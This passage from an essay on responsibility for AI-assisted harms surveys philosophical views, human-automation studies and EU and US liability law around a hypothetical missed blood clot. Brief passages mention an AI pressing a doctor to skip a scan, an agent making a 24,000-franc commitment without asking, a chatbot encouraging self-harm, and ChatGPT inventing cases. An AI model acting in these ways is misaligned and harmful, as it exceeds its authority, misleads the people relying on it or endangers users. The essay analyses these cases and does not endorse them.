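*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* goes further, arguing that robots cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires because they are engineered. On this view, making a machine more capable would not bring it closer to being responsible. But people do not choose their genes or upbringing either, so the argument works only if engineering a mind differs in some important way from bringing up a child. One possible difference is that a developer can shape a machine's values much more precisely than any parent can shape a child's, but this seems to be a difference of degree rather than the difference in kind that the argument requires.

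### The case for giving the machine a share

Strasser and Wilby (2023), in *The AI-Stance*, argue that a machine need not be either a full moral agent or a mere tool. Very young children do things together with adults long before they can pass the usual tests of whether they understand what others believe. Acting together therefore can't require a fully developed adult mind, and Strasser and Wilby see no reason why it should require a biological one. They propose a minimal kind of joint action in which the human and the machine must meet different conditions.

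They agree with Evans and colleagues that machines do not choose ends. But they recommend treating a machine in such an interaction as fully rational about means. It may be so expert in choosing means that people can leave that choice to it. They can therefore assign it some moral responsibility within the limited domain it was built for. A system may process more data than a person can and act before anyone has time to intervene. People who cannot anticipate what it will do might then deserve a smaller share of the responsibility.

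Many people's intuitions support the last step. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a soldier who orders a drone to fire and kills the wrong man because a manufacturing fault made it give him false information. Most people would probably hold him less responsible than if he had shot the man with a pistol. But that is not by itself a reason to blame the drone. Suppose an inquiry assigned three quarters of the responsibility for the chest-pain patient to the doctor and one quarter to the system. Nobody would answer for the system's quarter, so the inquiry would have created a small responsibility gap. Strasser and Wilby admit that nobody knows how to punish a machine, and suggest investigating liability insurance. Insurance could compensate the family, but somebody would have to pay the premiums, and the family would not get an explanation of what happened from the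 payment.

Christian List (2021) offered a better precedent in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Companies are not conscious and cannot be put in prison, but people still hold them responsible for what they do, beyond the responsibility of their employees. In his work with Pettit, List had set three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a morally significant choice, have the evidence and the ability needed to judge what is right, and control what it chooses. He argued tentatively that an AI system could in principle meet these conditions, which would make premise 4 false of that system. He also suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or someone has agreed to take over their liability.

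List's comparison means that anyone who thinks responsibility requires consciousness has to deny that companies are responsible or explain why they are different from machines. The natural explanation is that companies are made up of people, who can feel the effects of a fine, change the policy and apologise. The hospital's AI system has no such members. It could still be part of how the hospital makes decisions, much as a committee is, and then the hospital would be responsible for the system's recommendations.

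A current language model is quite competent at discussing the ethics of sending the man home, so List's condition about moral judgment no longer looks far-fetched. It is harder to show that the judgment controls what the model does. The models in the *SimpleToM* study often failed to apply what they had correctly worked out. A machine might similarly explain why a doctor should always consider a clot, and then recommend discharge without considering one.

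Some philosophers would give machines duties without blaming them. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders distinguished being the source of a moral wrong from being responsible for it. When a machine is the source, people can monitor, modify, disconnect or delete it without asking whether it has a mind. In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Floridi considered harms that arise from many small actions, none wrong in itself. He proposed holding everyone in the network that produces such a harm responsible, whatever they intended, so that they all have a reason to improve the network.

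In the hospital, the system's duty might be to flag early blood samples, and the hospital would retrain or replace the system if it missed too many. This is task responsibility under another name, and assigning it clearly would be useful. The man's death might then lead the hospital to correct a fault in the system as well as question the doctor.

*Moral agency without responsibility?* (Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) examines Floridi's approach and two others, and argues that only humans should count as moral agents, on the grounds that including machines obscures human responsibility and the different ways in which people and computers cause things to happen. The worry is reasonable, because a hospital could say that the system had failed in its duty and hold no person responsible. But it could do so only if nobody had the job of checking the system. If a named person has that job,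 saying that the machine has a duty does little harm.

### More people to answer than anyone can ask

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. By responsibility he means answerability, and contrary to premise 2, he denies that it requires control, foresight or fault. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind.

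He defends this with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver has done nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. The account may be very short, since sometimes he can say only that he did his best and it was not enough. If he shows that he took proper care, he avoids blame, but he was still the right person to ask for an account.

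Many people are in the lorry driver's position when an AI system causes harm. Engineers, testers, regulators, designers and users all contribute to what it does, and all have some obligation to guard against the harm. Kiener denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people contribute. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither can claim to be only half responsible. People escape responsibility only if their contribution played no part in the harm, as with an engineer whose faulty backup program never had to run.

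If holding one party responsible doesn't reduce another's responsibility, this also undermines the case for giving machines a share in order to be fair to their users. Even if the hospital's system were responsible for the man's death, the doctor would be no less answerable for it.

No family can question everybody who worked on a language model, and Kiener argues that singling out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone suitable could step forward and take responsibility, which would give others permission to hold that person answerable. The problem may be smaller than he makes it sound, because he accepts that people who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. The family could therefore begin with the doctor and the hospital, and go on to the company if their answers pointed to it.

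Kiener also doubts that people with a fair and workable practice of answering would need blame too, unless the answers revealed a fault. Many grieving families would disagree, and how people assign blame is a separate question. But his account explains better than the others why the family of a patient who died by bad luck has something to ask for.

The system contributed to the man's death, and the hospital could give it a duty to prevent such deaths. That may not be enough to meet Kiener's conditions, because answering, as he describes it, includes acknowledging one's part in the harm and assuring the family that one shares their values. The system could easily generate a message that did both, but the family would have no reason to take it as more than a letter from the company.

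### Who answers for the man with chest pain

The views differ in what they imply for the doctor who agreed to send the man home:

| View | Who answers for his death |
|---|---|
| Matthias; Sparrow | Perhaps nobody, if nobody could control or foresee the error; on Sparrow's reasoning, this counts against using the system |
| *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* | The doctor, if she knew or should have known that the system could miss a clot |
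| Nyholm | The doctor as supervisor, along with those at the hospital and company who manage the system |
| Köhler | Whoever failed to take proper care in building, buying or using it; nobody if they all took care |
| Schmidt and Loidolt; Evans and colleagues | Only people, including whoever set the system's goals |
| Strasser and Wilby | The doctor, perhaps with a smaller share, and the system for its choice of means |
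| List | People or the hospital for now; perhaps a future system that meets his conditions |
| Floridi | Everyone involved, with the system as something to correct and not to blame |
| Kiener | The doctor and everyone else who contributed and had a duty to prevent it, whether or not they were at fault |

As the case stands, the doctor is answerable on most of these views, because she could have found the warning signs in the nurse's notes. She may have a good excuse, since she had eleven other patients, but then the hospital has to explain why she had so many.

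The views differ more clearly if the doctor did nothing wrong. Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 patients with chest pain a year. Its doctors used to send home 30 who had clots, but with the system they send home only 10. The hospital has tested the system carefully, the doctor has read the notes, and the man is one of the 10. The doctors might even have caught his clot without the system. For Köhler, the man's death is an accident and nobody is responsible. Kiener would agree that nobody deserves blame, but he would still expect the doctor and the hospital to tell the family why they relied on a system that they knew would sometimes fail. The family is entitled to that explanation, even though the doctor and the hospital had good reason to use the system.

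The partner model raises a harder case. Suppose the doctor had meant to order a scan for a clot, but the machine kept arguing that the man had probably strained his calf and that the scan would expose him to radiation for little benefit, until she gave way. Strasser and Wilby would have the most reason here to reduce her share of the responsibility. Nyholm and Köhler would point out that she could have ordered the scan anyway. Köhler's comparison with dogs also puts a heavy duty on the company, since a breeder who sells a dog strong enough to drag its handler into the road should expect some of the blame.

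People already treat advice from human colleagues in much this way. A junior doctor whose consultant talks her out of a scan deserves less blame than one who never thought of it, but she still has to explain why she agreed. An inquiry can also call the consultant to explain himself, whereas if a machine persuaded her, it has to call the people who built the machine and the people who bought it. She is still better placed than if she had used a machine that gave only an answer, because she can repeat the argument that convinced her, and the patient's family can judge whether it should have convinced her.

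## How blame, legal duty and actual influence are divided in practice

In practice, other people will decide how to divide the responsibility, whatever share the doctor deserves. Investigators may find that she had little influence on the decision, because the system gathered the facts and proposed the discharge. The man's family and the newspapers may still blame her because she signed the form. A court may order the hospital or the software company to pay. Different parties can thus have the influence, take the blame and be held liable, and researchers have mostly studied these questions separately.

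### How much of the decision was hers

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to measure a person's influence on the final action. They calculate how much uncertainty about that action remains after accounting for everything the machine sensed, worked out and recommended, since whatever remains must come from the person.

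They measure uncertainty by entropy. For a decision *X* with possible outcomes *x*, this is

H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

An even choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that always comes out the same way has an entropy of 0. For a yes-or-no decision *X* on which the machine gives a recommendation *Y*, the person's causal responsibility is

H(*X* given *Y*) / H(*X*) = [H(*X* and *Y* together) − H(*Y*)] / H(*X*)

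Suppose the machine recommends discharge for half the patients, and the doctor departs from its recommendation at random in 5 per cent of cases, whatever it recommends. She then also discharges half the patients, so H(*X*) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty about her decision is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits, so her score is 0.29. If she departs from the recommendation in 20 per cent of cases, her score is 0.72. For illustration, the table also assumes that the machine is right for 95 per cent of patients and errs equally often in each direction.

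| What the doctor does | Her score | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 0 | 95 |
| Departs from it at random in 5% of cases | 0.29 | 90.5 |
| Departs from it only in the 5% of cases where it is wrong | 0.29 | 100 |
| Departs from it at random in 20% of cases | 0.72 | 77 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 50 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 5 |

The score doesn't depend on whether a doctor is right when she disagrees with the machine, and she can get the maximum score by deciding with a coin toss. A doctor who examines every patient carefully and agrees with the machine each time scores 0, even if she would have made the same decisions without it.

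Douer and Meyer use the measure to predict how much a person can contribute to a given arrangement, not to grade her work. The prediction assumes that she combines her own information with the machine's in the best possible way. If the machine is much better than she is, she should mostly follow it, so her predicted share is small even though she makes the final decision. Their example was an autonomous weapon whose operator can always override it. They concluded that policies of keeping a human "in the loop" are misleading, because an operator can have a major formal role but little effect on what happens.

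*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the measure predicts. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory and judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. The overlap was large for half of the students, which made them weak judges, and much smaller for the others, which made them strong ones. A red or green light showed a system's verdict. Every student worked with both a weak system, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87 per cent of the time.

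| Student | System | Predicted share of the decision (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69 | 77 |
| Weak | Strong | 12 | 46 |
| Strong | Weak | 87 | 85 |
| Strong | Strong | 47 | 60 |

The weak judges should have left nearly all of the decision to the strong system, but they kept almost half of it for themselves and did worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and copied the light. In a second experiment, 30 other weak judges kept 43 per cent of the decision.

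Those 30 students also used a system that could tell good items from bad equally well but was set to miss almost no defects, so it raised a false alarm for 65 per cent of the good items. With this system, their share rose to 85 per cent. A company can therefore shift influence back to the doctor by making its system more cautious, without giving her more information or improving her judgment.

On the whole, these students judged their contributions well. Across the six combinations of student and system, groups that had contributed more also rated their contribution higher, with a correlation of 0.94. The weak judges did overrate their ability compared with the strong system's. The ratings depended more on how good the system seemed than on what the student had done, so people using a system that seems better than it is could still misjudge their share.

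The students seem to have distinguished contributing from being responsible. In the first experiment, the weak judges rated their own contribution at 2.5 out of 7 when using the strong system, but gave 4.3 to the statement that a human using that system remains responsible for the classification.

These averages cannot settle what happened with one patient. For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, proposed two further scores. The first starts from the best estimate that all the available information supports. It is 0 if the system's information alone leads to that estimate, 1 if the person's own information does, and in between otherwise. The second describes how reasonable her action was, given what she knew:

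reasonableness = *e*^(*U* − *U*\*)

Here *U* is the expected value of what she did, and *U*\* is the expected value of the best option. If discharging the man was worth one unit less than ordering a scan, she scores *e*^(−1), or about 0.37. The choice of unit changes the result, so an inquiry would have to agree on a unit first.

Separating how much she contributed from how sensibly she acted is useful, but both scores take her information as given. If she never read the nurse's notes, discharging a man with two normal results may look quite reasonable. Neither score reflects why she didn't read them, which is what she most needs to explain.

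### Where people put the blame

The public is more willing than most philosophers to hold machines partly responsible. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 940 people in two studies to judge a driver and the car's warning system. In the main study, 746 people read about an AI assistant that was either switched off or warned the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The story ended in a crash or a narrow escape, and participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

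After a crash, people rated the active assistant's responsibility 47 points higher than the inactive one's, and rated the driver's 28 points lower when the assistant was active. They still rated the driver 68 points higher than the assistant. After a narrow escape, they rated the active assistant 137 points higher than the inactive one and about equal to the driver. The AI therefore got much more credit for success than blame for failure, while the driver's rating with an active assistant hardly depended on the outcome. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated, although participants only read about the voice.

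In the follow-up study, 194 people read the crash story with a warning device that was not described as AI. The device's responsibility rating did not rise when it was switched on. The driver's rating fell by 17 points, but this drop was not significant in the main analysis. The two studies therefore give stronger evidence that people assign AI responsibility they would not assign a simpler device, and weaker evidence that only AI reduces the driver's responsibility. People in both studies described the system as a tool, so calling an AI system a tool evidently doesn't stop people from holding it responsible.

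People also assign blame and duty differently. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two studies of 200 people each, using real bail cases from Florida. Either a human or an AI advised on the decision in one study and made it in the other. Participants blamed humans and AIs about equally and expected both to justify themselves, but were more inclined to assign the tasks and the authority to humans. This is almost the reverse of the common philosophical view that a machine can have tasks but cannot be blamed.

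Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that when a system explains its decisions, people may see it as an agent with its own reasons, and so blame it and overlook the company that built it. They fear that developers could take advantage of this. They did not test the claim in an experiment, but it applies with some force to a conversational AI that can defend any recommendation at length.

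*Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies in which 628 people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the last study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. Kiener may be right that one party's responsibility need not reduce another's, but people don't seem to assign blame that way. A company with a faulty system could therefore benefit if people focus on the doctor's mistake.

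### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to the automation, which had given them little practice at this kind of flying.

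A 2018 crash in Arizona shows that influence, blame and liability can fall on different parties. A self-driving test car being developed by Uber killed a woman who was wheeling her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash.

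The driver deserved some of the blame, because watching the road was her job and she wasn't doing it. But Uber had assigned her to monitor a machine that rarely needed her to intervene, which is a job people do badly.

Experiments suggest that the public makes little allowance for this. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated the responsibility of a driver, her car and its manufacturer from 0 to 100. According to PAVE, an education campaign about automated vehicles, participants mainly blamed the driver, although they recognised that the automation had made her less able to avoid the crash. *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that people held a supervisor more responsible when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. A hospital that names the doctor as the system's supervisor may therefore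 increase the blame she receives without increasing her influence.

### The legal duty to oversee

Lawmakers often respond to automated decisions by requiring a person to take part in them. The EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions "based solely on automated processing". Douer and Meyer point out that institutions can comply by adding a human who will rely largely on the system's information and who, by their measure, may contribute almost nothing to the decision.

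The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more demanding. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a system produces. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

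These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new start date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Being aware of a bias offers modest protection against it. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, most participants took advice from a model they rated as unreliable. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, adds that people who share a task with a machine may feel less responsible for it, much as they do when they share it with co-workers. If so, working with the system may weaken the sense of duty that the law depends on.

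Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known criticism of such rules. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by giving governments an excuse to use faulty algorithms and letting agencies and vendors shift accountability to the algorithms' operators. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review the case before the algorithm is used.

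Green may have been slightly too pessimistic, since people do catch some of a machine's errors under the right conditions. His remedy does not depend on how well they do this, because the hospital could measure the doctor's oversight with practice cases that contain known errors. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test. Without one, neither the hospital nor a regulator can know whether her oversight protects anyone.

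### Who pays

A family seeking compensation in Europe will soon be able to rely on the new EU Product Liability Directive. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the family can claim against its maker without proving carelessness. The family must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death. A judge can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the judge can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the death, once the family has shown that this is likely.

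The maker cannot reduce what it owes the family by pointing to the doctor's mistake, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital later. This protects the family from the effects of the moral crumple zone, though it does not protect the doctor's reputation. But a wrong recommendation does not prove a defect, because even a well-made system will occasionally miss a clot. If the system was not defective, the family would have to sue the doctor or the hospital under national negligence law, and would normally have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

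The California law AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence. The law does not determine how they should share the cost. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes dividing it according to how the person and the machine were working together at the harmful step. Yao uses Bratman's conditions for shared activity to find where the joint plan broke down, then applies rules that courts already use for people. This approach does not claim that machines really share plans.

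If the user controls every step, ordinary product law applies. If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. In a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would look first to the companies that let the agent make such a commitment without asking, unless the user had knowingly authorized it to spend.

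A machine may abandon the user's goal for another, as when a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm. Yao compares this to an employee going off on business of his own. In that case, the user would not be liable, but the developer would be strictly liable for selling a system that could drift in this way.

One weakness of the analogies is that a human contractor or a wayward employee can be sued, whereas a machine has no money, so Yao has to put the developer in its place. The old rules alone do not establish that the developer should be liable, though that may well be good policy. The contractor rule might also reward users for giving vague orders, since they would then have less control over how the work is done. Yao answers that users who knowingly grant too much autonomy should bear part of the fault.

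The doctor's case is closer to that of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao compares following an AI's recommendation to relying on a specialist, whose advice a professional has a duty to question. The doctor's share of the fault depends on what the system showed her. If it presented the discharge as safe, without sources or any sign of uncertainty, the developer might be liable for misleading her. If it displayed a warning that it had not used the nurse's notes and she ignored it, most of the fault would be hers.

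Yao would require developers to do four things:

- have the agent ask for confirmation before it does anything irreversible, expensive, legally significant or likely to affect other people
- show sources and uncertainty when someone might rely on a recommendation for an important decision
- check during long tasks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goals
- keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed, with courts free to draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing

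Professionals would have to verify what they rely on, and users would have to be careful about the powers they grant. These demands are mostly sensible, and judges could check many of them without understanding how a model works. But if a warning shifts liability to the doctor, the developer has a reason to warn her about everything, and she would then be liable for overlooking the one warning in forty that mattered. Courts could prevent this by asking whether a warning was specific and whether a busy professional could reasonably have acted on it.

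### Judgments that nobody owns

Courts usually get involved only after someone has been harmed. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes an earlier failure, "unowned judgment", in which AI shapes an evaluation or decision and no person or institution is willing to take responsibility for it. In Ye's view, rules that address only whether someone used AI miss this problem.

In academic peer review, one reviewer may use a model to polish criticisms she worked out herself, while another submits a model's criticisms without being able to defend them. Both used AI, but only the first owns her judgment. A third reviewer could own a criticism that a model wrote if she assessed it independently and agreed with it. In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to detect reviewers who had broken a ban on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye objects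 that organisers learn very little from detecting a model's involvement about which judgments a reviewer handed over.

Journalists, by contrast, can lose credit for work they stand behind if they admit to using AI. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI for drafting and translation but hid this from colleagues, who might have thought them lazy. They seem to fear that AI would get credit for their work, much as the machine in Longin's study got generous credit when things went well. Hiding their AI use also keeps newsrooms from discussing which uses are harmless and which hand over an editor's judgment.

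Ye wants institutions to record what the AI did, such as editing language or recommending a decision, and to identify the judgments that a specific person must own. That person must be able to explain the judgment, endorse it, answer challenges and make sure errors are corrected. Ye also wants institutions to let people disclose AI use without automatic punishment. The proposal requires much less of the companies that supply the systems, which is a serious omission if a system's design makes its judgments hard to own. *Owning what one did not make* suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that people who feel they had little influence on a piece of work may also feel less obliged to explain it.

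In the emergency department, the decision to discharge a patient would be an obvious one for the doctor to own. But ticking a box labelled "I understand and endorse this decision" would take her one click and mainly help the hospital defend itself legally. A senior colleague could instead pick two or three of her discharges each week and ask her what she had ruled out and why. If she could not answer, the hospital would find out before a patient died, and could ask whether she had been careless or had not had time to think.
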